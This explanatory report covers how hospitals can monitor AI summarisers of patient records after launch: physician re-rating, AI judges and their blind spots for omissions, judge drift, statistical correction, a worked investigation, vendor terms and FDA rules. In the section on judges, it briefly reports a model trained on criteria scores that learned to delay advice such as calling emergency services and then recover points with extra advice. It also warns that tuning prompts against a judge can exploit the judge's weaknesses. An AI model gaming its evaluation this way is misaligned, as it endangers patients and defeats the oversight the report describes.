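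The time a draft stays open on the screen can also help show whether the physician checked it. Five seconds is too short to check a 200-word hospital course against a week of notes. But a long time is weak evidence of checking, because the physician may have left the draft open while seeing another patient.

### How common monitoring is

Some hospitals may regularly re-rate summaries without publishing the results. Surveys could show how common this is, but the available evidence mostly concerns clinical AI in general. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues, which found that hospitals differed substantially in how they evaluated AI tools and monitored them after launch. The review doesn't give the percentage of hospitals that monitor their tools, and some that do may only check that the software runs, so a survey would have to ask separately about repeated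 clinical review.

The same review searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies among 628 separate records. Few of these involved direct monitoring in live use, and radiology had the largest share. The review classes its studies of language models as evidence about safety before launch, not as evidence that monitoring works afterwards. It excluded preprints and hospitals' own unpublished reports, so it may have missed some existing monitoring.

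Studies of other AI tools show that clinicians can repeat their checks after launch. In one study in the review, Thomas and colleagues (2023) had consultants reread cases, looked for cases the AI had missed, investigated the causes and compared software versions. A hospital could use the same process for serious omissions in summaries.

In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies, with an emphasis on US hospitals, and concluded that hospitals use continuous surveillance too little. They also found gaps in the rules on monitoring after launch. Those rules may not cover summarisers at all, so regulators may not ask hospitals for later ratings. The Groningen team writes that its tool doesn't count as a medical device under European rules, and Kim and colleagues write that South Korea exempts documentation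 software unless it makes medical judgements.

A third review, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), covers 12 studies. Nearly all of them had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after deployment. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live, but it may have continued without being described in the studies. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, up to about 22% of all deployments could still have formal clinician oversight.

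## What AI judges add and what they miss

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's summary against written criteria. It takes seconds per summary, compared with ten minutes for a physician, so a hospital can score every summary instead of a sample. Scoring every summary removes most of the chance variation that makes small rounds so hard to interpret, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently, such as missing a particular kind of mistake.

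### Scoring the whole text or checking each claim

One kind of AI judge receives the patient's notes, the summary and a scorecard, and marks the whole summary on each item. The marks cover style as well as content, and a hospital can compare them directly with physicians' marks. But readers can't tell from a 3 for thoroughness which fact is missing unless the judge also gives its reasons.

The other kind of AI judge splits the summary into single claims and looks for each one in the record, as Stanford's check of ChatEHR does. In the invented pneumonia summary, it should catch the false claims about apixaban and physiotherapy. It would not catch the missing lung nodule, because the summary contains no claim about it.

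### The Wisconsin judge

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) built an AI judge that fills in their scorecard, PDSQI-9. They used 200 summaries that physicians had already rated, 160 for development and 40 for testing. They gave each candidate model the same notes, summary, reader's specialty and scorecard that the physicians had seen. They also tried adding rated examples, training smaller models on the physicians' scores, and having several models discuss each summary.

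OpenAI's o3-mini did best when its prompt included five rated examples. The table compares it with other judges, using some figures from Liao and Chen (2026), in *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*.

| Judge | Intraclass correlation with physicians | Median difference from physicians (middle half of differences) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0 (0 to +1) |
| o3-mini, no examples | 0.803 | 0 (0 to +1) |
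| Several o3-mini judges in discussion | 0.768 | 0 (−1 to +1) |
| DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 0.762 | 0 (0 to +1) |
| Mixtral 8x22B, no examples | 0.733 | +1 (0 to +1) |

Discussion between AI judges did not improve the correlation with physicians' ratings. In one case, two judges gave a summary 5 for organization because it was in date order. A single judge detected a fact placed at the wrong time and gave the summary 3, as the physicians had.

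The correlation of 0.818 is between the median scores from seven runs of the judge and the median scores from seven physicians. It measures consistency, so it can't show whether the judge scores too high. The score differences suggest that it does, since o3-mini usually matched the physicians or scored a point higher. The 0.818 also appears to be the reliability of the average of the two sets of scores. If so, the agreement between the two sets is about 0.69, close to the 0.677 that Croxford and colleagues report for another measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

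Agreement may be lower in a hospital with one competent tool, because the researchers deliberately made some of the test summaries bad. If the summaries varied half as much and the disagreements stayed the same size, agreement would fall from 0.69 to about 0.53. Croxford and colleagues also replaced individual physicians with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's agreement, but replacing one of seven raters has little effect on the panel's overall agreement.

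The judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents per summary, while Liao and Chen price ten minutes of a physician's time at $50. At those rates, rating each of 1,000 summaries once would cost $50 with the judge and $50,000 with a physician.

In November 2026 UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, announced that any hospital could use the judge free through Epic's open-source repository. The announcement, WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI 'judge' to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), also reports that UW Health already monitors its live AI summaries and draft clinic notes with PDSQI-9, but gives no scores from that monitoring. The judge's prompt had been in the repository since at least May 2025. The judge's published agreement with physicians is for a January 2025 version of o3-mini, so a hospital that runs the same prompt on a newer model would have to repeat the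 comparison. Hospitals have another reason to repeat it, because Epic helped build the judge and also sells summarisers that the judge will score.

Other studies have found worse results. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) compared six openly available models, used as judges, with experts on four sets of German clinical texts, including discharge summaries. The judges put 57.2% of individual ratings in a different category from the experts and missed 10.2% of clinical errors. They also rated accuracy and concision too generously. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support tool for children's care, in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

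### Duke's claim-by-claim check

Duke used a claim-checking judge for its record-search tool, Scout. In a pilot from 22 September to 31 December 2025, staff sent Scout 6,641 queries, 54% of them for summaries and other broad chart reviews. They rated only 277 of the answers (4.2%) and gave 173 of those a 4 or 5 out of 5.

Gao and colleagues tested the judge on Scout's output for the 70 patient cases in its trial, not on the pilot's queries. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each claim with the chart and sorted the unsupported ones into hallucinations and inaccuracies. It counted 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 of the 70 outputs.

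The team then checked every claim in five outputs by hand. The judge had passed 170 of the 187 claims, and the reviewers agreed with all 170. It had flagged the other 17, but the chart supported 11 of them. The judge had missed evidence that Scout cited correctly for some of these claims and mistaken a reworded fact for a wrong one in others. Two of the remaining six claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The judge put the share of unsupported claims at 9%, while the reviewers put it at 3%.

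A constant rate of false flags would inflate the error count equally in every round and matter little for monitoring. But a new model that paraphrases more freely could get more false flags and look less accurate than the old one even if it wasn't. Five patients are also too few to settle how good such judges are. *One note in three*, an audit of AI scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), cites a study of AI-written hospital courses in which the best claim checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

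Duke's monitoring scheme has three parts:

- Clinical experts review Scout's answers for each new use, as well as a sample from live use.
- The reviewed cases go into a gold-standard set, a growing collection of cases with known verdicts.
- A judge, calibrated against that set, scores answers periodically and whenever the prompt or model changes.

The gold-standard set lets Duke test a new model on familiar cases before anyone relies on it. The set can't cover kinds of patients or requests that Duke hasn't seen, so the experts still have to review samples from live use. Gao and colleagues call the scheme an initial step and report no results from repeated rounds.

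### Why judges miss omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested how well judges find missing facts in notes of medical consultations. The researchers altered copies of complete notes, removing one fact from 293 copies and adding or changing something in 202. They tried eight judge designs. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score from 0 to 10, and each design ran once or eight times per note.

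The judges scored the altered copy below the complete note 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or changed content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact. Ties counted as half, and chance would produce 50%.

In live use, the judge has no complete copy to compare with, so it has to assess each note on its own. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. The judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness caught about 40% of the omissions but also flagged about a third of the complete notes.

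A likely reason is that a missing fact, unlike an invented one, leaves no words in the note for the judge to check against the source. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and having software improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one was in the note helped. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which did everything in one prompt and gave the model more room to reason, caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

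The eight basic judges had no room to reason, and a judge from a second model family did better with one of the same prompts, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Newer judges may miss less. But a hospital chart is much longer than a consultation, and most of its facts don't belong in a summary. Even for consultations, a crude version of the method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because real notes don't include everything.

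For monitoring, a judge that misses most omissions can still be useful if its flags become more common when omissions do. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries a month and the share with a serious omission doubles from 8% to 16%. If the detection rates for consultation notes also held for these summaries, the judges would flag:

| Judge | Flags when 8% have an omission | Flags when 16% do |
|---|---|---|
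| Best basic judge that gives scores | 66 | 68 |
| Lists facts first, in separate steps | 45 | 62 |
| Lists facts first, in one prompt | 87 | 111 |

The basic judge would barely detect the change. The judge with separate steps would detect it, but the hospital would need about 2,600 summaries from each period for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with about 255 if physicians rated them and noticed every omission. Running a judge on 2,600 summaries is cheap, so the method could work in a large hospital, though it would be slow in a small one.

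### Tools made to find omissions

OmitEHR, the Stanford tool that Lin and colleagues developed, estimates which facts matter by learning which sentences in the notes tended to make it into hospital courses that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. A judge then checks whether the AI draft covers each one, and any that the draft doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

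Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI drafts. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per draft, compared with 3.3 when a language model decided which facts mattered. Omissions that both clinicians confirmed averaged 2.8 per draft, compared with 0.7 when the language model decided. Screening a draft took less than 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents.

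These results show that many candidates were real omissions, but they don't show how many omissions the tool missed. Its top 100 sentences included only about half of those reflected in clinicians' own summaries. The tool may also copy clinicians' habits. If past hospital courses often left out incidental lung nodules, the tool could learn to rank nodules low and miss the omission in the pneumonia summary.

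In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, physicians choose the key facts for each patient, and several models vote on whether a summary contains each one. Physicians list the facts only once per patient, and the models can then check every later version of the tool on the same patients. This suits a fixed test set, but each new sample of patients would need new lists.

### A judge trained on clinicians' grades

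Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained an AI judge on clinicians' past grades instead of giving it a scorecard. The discharge summaries came from Salford Royal Hospital in England and dated from 2017 to 2021, so staff had written them, not AI. Clinicians had graded 1,876 of them, about 47 a month, as part of a project to improve the summaries.

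The team trained a version of Meta's Llama 4 to predict whether a clinician would call a section "perfect". On summaries held back from training, it matched the clinicians 93% of the time for actions the family doctor should take, 92% for advice to patients and 85% for medication changes. It then scored 107,000 summaries from the same period in about 14 minutes.

About 70% of the graded summaries had a perfect section on actions for the family doctor. Chance alone can move that figure by 13 percentage points either way with 47 summaries a month, but by only about 3 with the 1,000 a month that the team plotted. Hudson and colleagues write that the larger dataset revealed trends that sampling could not detect. In their clearest example, the larger dataset removed a false trend, an apparent dip at the end of 2019. They suggest that some of the project's apparent effects may also have been due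 to small samples.

The judge's input was only the text of each section, not the patient's record. It could learn to recognize a medication list that looked clear and complete, but it could not check whether the list was right. That would be a bigger problem with AI summaries, which can read smoothly even when they leave out information.

### When the judge changes

An AI judge is also a model, so updating it or editing its prompt can change its scores even when the summaries stay the same. Fox and colleagues had an AI model propose errors in notes from three commercial scribes, then had a panel of models, including that one, confirm or reject them. For 1,295 of the proposed errors, they changed only the instruction for the confirming step. The share confirmed was 9.3% with a strict instruction and 79.0% with a lenient one.

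Neither percentage is the true error rate. A physician agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the strict process had confirmed, but also judged nine of nine that it had rejected to be real. The rate also depended on the model. With the same strict instruction, one model working alone found errors in 27.8% of a sample of notes, and another model found them in 54.8%.

A hospital should therefore fix the judge's model version, prompt, examples and settings before it scores the baseline. If any of these has to change, the hospital can have the new judge score the saved baseline summaries again, which would cost about $50 for 1,000 at the Wisconsin price. It also has to compare the new judge's scores with physicians' scores. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) assesses reliability by testing whether judges are accurate, whether irrelevant features such as length sway them, and whether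 different judges make the same mistakes.

Vendors don't always announce changes to the judge model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects them with an anchor set of outputs that people have already scored. The current judge keeps rescoring these same outputs, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the scores on new outputs do, or shortly afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

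Li tested this on general-purpose text, not medical records. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt also set off the alarm for the system, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's test keeps the same false-alarm rate no matter how often a team checks the results.

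With an anchor set and some fresh physician ratings, a hospital can tell several causes apart:

| What changed | Judge's scores for new summaries | Judge's scores for anchors | Physicians' scores minus the judge's, for new summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summaries got worse in a way the judge detects | Fall | Same | Same |
| The summaries got worse in a way the judge misses | Same | Same | Falls |
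| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall | Rises |
| The physicians became stricter | Same | Same | Falls |

The second and fourth rows look identical, so the physicians also need to rescore some anchors. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed cases can't show whether a judge still works on the hospital's current patients. Clinicians have to review new cases to check that.

### Correcting a judge with a few physician ratings

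Those fresh ratings can also correct the judge's average. Li's system builds on a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of expensive labels to correct a large number of cheap predictions. Suppose the judge scores all N summaries from a period and physicians rate a random n of them. The estimate of the average physician score is

(mean judge score for all N) + (mean of physician score minus judge score for the n)

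For example, an AI judge scores 1,000 summaries, with an average of 4.50. Physicians rate a random sample of 50 and give an average of 4.14, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 4.46. The judge's scores are therefore 0.32 points too high on average in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 4.50 − 0.32 = 4.18.

The judge's average for the 50 summaries was slightly lower than for all 1,000, which suggests that the physicians happened to receive slightly worse summaries than usual. The correction adjusts for this. If both sets of scores typically vary by 0.6 points and have a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval is 4.05 to 4.31, compared with 3.97 to 4.31 using the physicians' ratings alone.

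The gain depends on how closely the judge's scores match the physicians' ratings. With a weak judge, the simple formula can give a worse estimate than the physician ratings alone. Statisticians avoid this by multiplying every judge score in the formula by a weight. When the judge's scores and the physicians' ratings vary equally, the best weight is about equal to their correlation. The table shows how many physician ratings alone would be as informative as 50 combined with the judge's 1,000 scores.

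| Correlation between judge and physicians | Simple formula | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 208 | 217 |

The physicians' sample must be random. If they rate only summaries that the judge has flagged, the correction will reflect only those summaries. The same version of the judge also has to score everything in the round, so that a change in the judge between rounds won't bias the estimate. If the judge becomes 0.2 points stricter, the first part of the formula falls by 0.2 and the second rises by the same amount.

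The formula also works for yes-or-no results, such as whether a summary has a serious omission, but the judge adds little in these cases. If 8% of summaries have an omission, the flags from the judge that lists facts in separate steps would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the real omissions. Adding that judge would make 50 physician ratings about as informative as 55 ratings alone.

### Which part of the work a judge can replace

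A hospital whose AI judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with its physicians' scores could halve the number of summaries physicians rate, from 100 to 50, and still estimate the average score almost as precisely. But it would lose nearly half of its information about serious omissions. It would do better to keep all 100 in the random sample and have the judge score organization, clarity and concision while the physicians look for missing facts and serious errors. Physicians would still need to score some summaries in full to correct the judge's scores. This would save less time than the judge's speed suggests, because physicians would still have to read every chart in the sample.

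A judge can also check far more summaries for false statements than physicians can. In Duke's small test, the reviewers found no errors among the claims the judge had passed, so physicians could spend most of their checking time on flagged claims. They should also read a random sample of unflagged summaries, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend, because the judge may have missed errors.

Because an AI judge can score every summary, a hospital can also monitor each department separately. In one of Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate monitors did. If one ward's judge scores fell, the hospital could have physicians rate extra summaries from that ward.

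The judge becomes less useful as a check once the hospital uses its scores to improve the tool. If a team tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it may have chosen the prompt whose errors the judge is worst at finding. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model that was trained on scores from a list of criteria and learned to delay advice such as calling emergency services, then recover the lost points with extra advice. Physicians who haven't seen the judge's scores should therefore compare the new version with the old one before the hospital switches.

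## From a poor result to a decision

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. If a re-rating round finds twice as many serious errors as the baseline, but the scores go to a committee that next meets in six weeks, clinicians will keep reading summaries from the same system until then.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had a way to correct the tool in response and people who could interpret the results. Many hospitals have neither, and in interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions reported ad hoc methods. One physician described checking a tool "at some time point down the road" to see whether it still matched its published performance. Conteh and colleagues cite a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after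 implementation in 2024, but most of those had no continuous drift detection. Both sources cover clinical AI in general, not just summarisers.

### The parts of a monitoring plan

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, convened hospital leaders to work out what a health system can reasonably require. IHI's *AI Monitoring* sets a minimum of a fixed interval, a list of measures, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep the tool. It describes methods for generative AI as still at an early stage and lists structured clinician review among the first options.

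Stanford Health Care's plans also name who must act and what they must do. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework behind these plans, which has three parts:

- **System integrity:** whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes to other hospital systems have affected it.
- **Performance:** whether the tool stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore its input, changes.
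- **Impact:** whether clinicians and patients still benefit from it.

For a summariser, periodically re-extracting test patients' records, as Stanford does, checks system integrity, and rerunning a test set after a model update checks performance. OwnYourAI, an AI company, lists user feedback, benchmark scores and breaches of guardrails (limits on what the model may output) as measures for generative tools in its summary of the framework. Impact needs separate measures because an accurate summary may save no time or go unread.

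Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that smaller health systems may not have, and that large organisations often have conflicting priorities and definitions of success. For example, a finance department might judge a summariser by the minutes it saves, while ward physicians judge it by what it leaves out. If they agree on a threshold before the first round, they are less likely to argue over whether a poor result matters.

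The University of California, San Francisco, has published more about how it chooses its measures. Its *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a pilot of the process on AI scribes. The team collected possible measures from published studies, and a panel of clinicians, data scientists and others rated each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Smaller groups then worked out the sampling, data sources and analysis for measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility.

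This process produces a list of measures that a hospital can use, but the feasibility score could exclude omissions, the most important measure for summaries. Finding omissions requires reading charts, so a panel might rate this measure 9 for importance and 3 for feasibility. The hospital would then be left with easier measures, such as how often physicians edit drafts, which are weak evidence of quality. UCSF's public description also covers only how measures are chosen. It doesn't cover how to respond when a measure gets worse, which is the focus of Stanford's plans.

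A hospital with 1,000 AI summaries a month might adopt a plan like this:

| Measure | Interval | Threshold | Who responds | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that produce no summary | Daily | More than 2% | IT lead | Find the fault and warn users |
| Serious errors in 60 random summaries | Quarterly, and after any known update | 10 or more | Clinical lead | Start an investigation within two days |
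| Average score, adjusted with 40 anchors | Same as above | A fall of more than 0.2 points | Clinical lead | Start an investigation within two days |
| Errors that harmed a patient or nearly did | As reported | One | Patient-safety officer | Trace the cause the same day |
| Time saved and share of drafts used | Every six months | No measurable benefit | Department head | Decide whether to keep the tool |

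At some hospitals in IHI's group, a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each tool. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board above the stewards. A hospital can combine these arrangements, but each row of the plan should name one person, because three people who share a task may each assume another has started it.

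### Following one low round to a decision

Suppose ten of the 100 summaries in this hospital's baseline had a serious error. In the July to September round, physicians find serious errors in 12 of 60 summaries. The average score has fallen by 0.1 points, which is within its limit, but 12 is over the threshold of ten, so the clinical lead starts an investigation.

The quickest checks, for stricter rating and a changed case mix, come first. The panel also rated 40 anchors, the old summaries used to show whether the panel has changed. It found serious errors in five of them, compared with four at baseline, so stricter rating probably explains little of the rise. At baseline, 7.5% of short-stay summaries and 20% of long-stay summaries had a serious error. Long stays have grown from 20% to 25% of the sample, which would raise the expected number of summaries with a serious error only from 6 to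 6.4 in 60.

The clinical lead then reads the 12 failed summaries alongside the patients' charts and the saved text that the model received. Nine of the summaries date from after 18 August, when the radiology department introduced a new report template. Seven of those nine leave out an important scan finding that was in the chart but not in the text the model received. The vendor's software looks for a heading called "Impression", but the new template calls that section "Conclusion".

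The new model that the vendor installed on 8 September did not cause the omissions, though at first it seemed the obvious cause. Three of the seven summaries were written before that date, and the scan findings were not in the input to either model. They would still have been missing if the hospital had gone back to the old model.

The clinical lead immediately adds a warning to every summary saying that scan results may be missing. Physicians then rate 100 more summaries, drawn at random from those written since 18 August. The team leaves the original 60 out of its new estimate because their high error rate prompted the investigation. Twenty-four of the 100 new summaries have a serious error (95% interval 17% to 33%). The rate is 36% for patients who had a scan (20 of 55) and 9% for the rest (4 of 45).

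The hospital has four main options:

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool, with a warning | The fault is minor, or readers can easily check for it | Readers may stop noticing the warning |
| Restrict it | The fault affects a group of patients that software can identify | The group may be wider than the team thinks |
| Roll it back | The fault began with an update, and the earlier version worked | The old version may be unavailable, and any improvements are lost |
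| Switch it off | Dangerous errors are common, or nobody can find their cause | Clinicians lose the tool's help, and they make errors too |

Published lists of responses to a poor result are similar. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk, and DiMe's sequence is pause, recalibrate, retire. Recalibration adjusts a prediction tool's risk estimates to match what happens to patients. The nearest equivalent for a summariser is changing its prompt or how it retrieves notes.

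The hospital restricts the tool by turning it off for patients who have had a scan since 18 August. It keeps the tool for everyone else, although with only 45 summaries the true error rate in that group could be as high as 21%. The vendor then adds the new heading to its software. The team runs the corrected version on 50 saved records of patients with scans, and physicians find serious errors in five of the new summaries. That is 10% (interval 4% to 21%), well below the earlier 36%. The hospital restores the tool for these patients and checks them again in the next round.

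Repairing the software doesn't help patients who have already gone home, so the hospital also has to search for scan reports that advise follow-up and compare them with the summaries written since 18 August. Where a summary left out the advice, a clinician contacts the patient's doctor. If the 71-year-old with the lung nodule were one of these patients, she could still get the repeat scan as a result of this search.

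### The costs of false alarms and missed declines

The threshold of ten serious errors is a compromise. If the true baseline rate is exactly 10%, the chances for a round of 60 summaries are:

| Serious errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year of four rounds | Chance that one round detects a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 46% | 87% |
| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 11 | 13% | 68% |
| 12 | 6% | 55% |

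A false alarm in this plan could take about 18 hours of a physician's time for 100 extra ratings, plus the time to check the anchors and read the failed summaries. Often it would take less, because the early checks may settle the question. If a round misses a doubling of serious errors, about 300 more summaries with a serious error will reach clinicians before the next round. Some clinicians will catch the errors, but nobody knows how many.

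Raising the threshold from 10 to 12 would avoid about one false alarm every four years, but a round would then miss 45% of such doublings instead of 21%. The lower threshold is better as long as an alarm only starts an investigation.

The balance changes if every alarm switches the tool off. A tool that writes 1,000 summaries a month could save physicians up to 50 hours, based on three minutes per summary, the largest saving in Stanford's logs for its discharge drafts. Switching the tool off may also improve safety less than expected, because UCSF's reviewers found an average of 1.82 errors in physicians' own narratives. A hospital therefore needs stronger evidence to switch a tool off than to investigate it, unless it finds a dangerous error that could clearly happen again, such as a summary that draws on another patient's chart.

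Frequent false alarms can also make people less willing to respond. IHI describes a model for predicting heart-failure readmissions that passed its main accuracy test, yet most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. A care team that gets ten alerts for every one or two readmissions will soon ignore the alerts. The same could happen with repeated checks of AI-written summaries. If serious errors double in one quarter out of 20, only 36% of alarms at the threshold of ten will be real, compared with 67% at 12. Physicians who rate 100 extra summaries should know before they start that most investigations may find nothing.

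### When the vendor controls the model

The invented hospital could find the cause because it had the text the model received and the date of the update. A hospital that buys its summariser may have neither unless its contract requires them. Four terms matter most:

- **Notice of updates.** The vendor tells the hospital in advance about changes to the model, the prompt and the way the software selects notes. Notice of model changes alone would miss many of the edits that affect quality.
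- **Version records.** Each stored summary carries a label for the version that produced it.
- **A test period.** The hospital can run the new version on saved records, or alongside the old one without showing its output to clinicians, before the switch.
- **The right to revert.** The vendor keeps the old version available for an agreed time. Without this, a hospital that finds a problem can only restrict the tool, switch it off or wait for a repair.

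Vendors can't always promise all of this, because many buy the underlying model from another company. If that company retires a model, the vendor may be unable to bring it back. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate notice of changes and "version pinning", a commitment to keep supplying one fixed version of a model. The consultancy had earlier proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. A hospital could do the same with a few dozen saved records.

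Hospitals can also ask for the vendor's own test results. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into record software. Its developers test engineering changes in controlled experiments before release and score its output against criteria written for each case. A vendor that works this way could send hospitals the scores for the old and new versions with each notice.

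In 2026, hospital leaders pressed vendors to do more after launch. Dyrda (2026), in *'AI is a living organism'*, interviewed the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians about what vendors owe hospitals once a tool is live. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports a related complaint from health IT leaders in Los Angeles, who said that new AI products go through a committee but AI features that vendors switch on inside software the hospital already owns do not. They also argued that this would change what a partnership with a vendor means. A summariser can arrive this way, as a new button in the record system, and the hospital would then have no baseline for later physician ratings.

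Hospitals are more used to asking questions before they buy an AI tool than after. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports on interviews with 25 health-system executives, in which 92% of organisations said they evaluated outside AI tools before deployment. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others held only a limited pilot. A formal test can also serve as a baseline if the hospital keeps the ratings and records, but an informal pilot usually can't.

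### What industry guidance covers

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, has written guidance specifically for discharge summaries. In its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, CHAI recommends testing before launch with PDQI-9, the older scorecard for doctors' notes, and DocLens. DocLens takes the important facts from an expert's summary and checks how many of them the AI summary contains, so it can detect omissions if the expert included the right facts. CHAI also tells hospitals to compare PDQI-9 scores across patient groups.

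CHAI's framework gives much less guidance on what to do after launch. In the version on CHAI's website, most of the recommended measures have blank spaces for the monitoring interval, the party responsible and whether to notify the other party of significant changes. The post-deployment part has five headings, each with empty lines for a method and a metric. The only advice on later checks is a remark in the pre-launch part that accuracy should be assessed over time on the same measures. A hospital can use the framework to choose a test, but must decide for itself how often to repeat it and what to do about a poor result.

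CHAI has also been building a public registry of AI products. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* (2025) reports that CHAI was considering how to add monitoring results. If it did, and hospitals used the same measures, a buyer could see how a summariser had performed elsewhere after launch.

### Whether summarisers count as medical devices

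US device rules probably don't cover most summarisers that clinicians use. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as notes and test results.
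3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for its recommendations independently and doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

The guidance lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among its examples of software that meets the third condition. A tool that drafts a hospital course from written notes, for a physician who can open the chart, probably meets the other three. But a tool that reads scans or gives treatment recommendations directly to patients would be a device. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it.

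The fourth condition depends on how the developer intends clinicians to use the software. In the NYU Langone pilot, some clinicians skipped the full notes because they had the summary. The guidance calls this risk automation bias and says that people may fail to act when software doesn't prompt them. A clinician could, for example, fail to follow up a lung nodule that the summary omitted. Even so, a summariser can fall outside the rules on the assumption that readers will check it.

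Local device rules also don't cover Groningen's tool or South Korea's documentation software, so in all three places regular re-rating may depend on each hospital's own policy.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider rules for generative AI that counts as a medical device. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions and asked for comments by 19 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring in the FDA's paper: repeating the pre-approval tests, having clinicians review samples at intervals, and watching for drift. The second is close to having physicians re-rate summaries periodically.

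The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this exchange because a test before launch covers only one version of a model on one set of patients. Lenz (2026) is more cautious, writing in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The exchange would be safe for patients only if the monitoring could detect a serious problem soon enough and the FDA could make the company act on it. Lenz notes that such controls may require new legal powers.

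Companies also have to work out how to detect and assess changes that an outside supplier makes to the underlying model. Under one proposal, model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. This would help the FDA and device makers, but a hospital would still need its own agreement with the vendor.

None of this is binding, as the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to Innolitics, the paper notes that documentation tools may not be devices. Many summarisers could therefore be exempt even if the FDA adopts regular clinician review.

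### Who should monitor, and who should pay

The FDA asks in its paper how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, most of whose authors work for Google, proposes that developers track drift and system stability while hospitals check whether clinicians can use the tool safely in their work. Clinical and development teams would together set the thresholds for each use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that contracts and governance arrangements specify who monitors what.

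It makes sense for vendors to do part of the work, because they know when the software changes and may see the same fault at many hospitals. But a vendor that rates its own summaries has an interest in good scores, and it may not have access to the full charts. Hospitals have the charts and the physicians, but IHI writes that most are not yet staffed or funded to monitor AI comprehensively.

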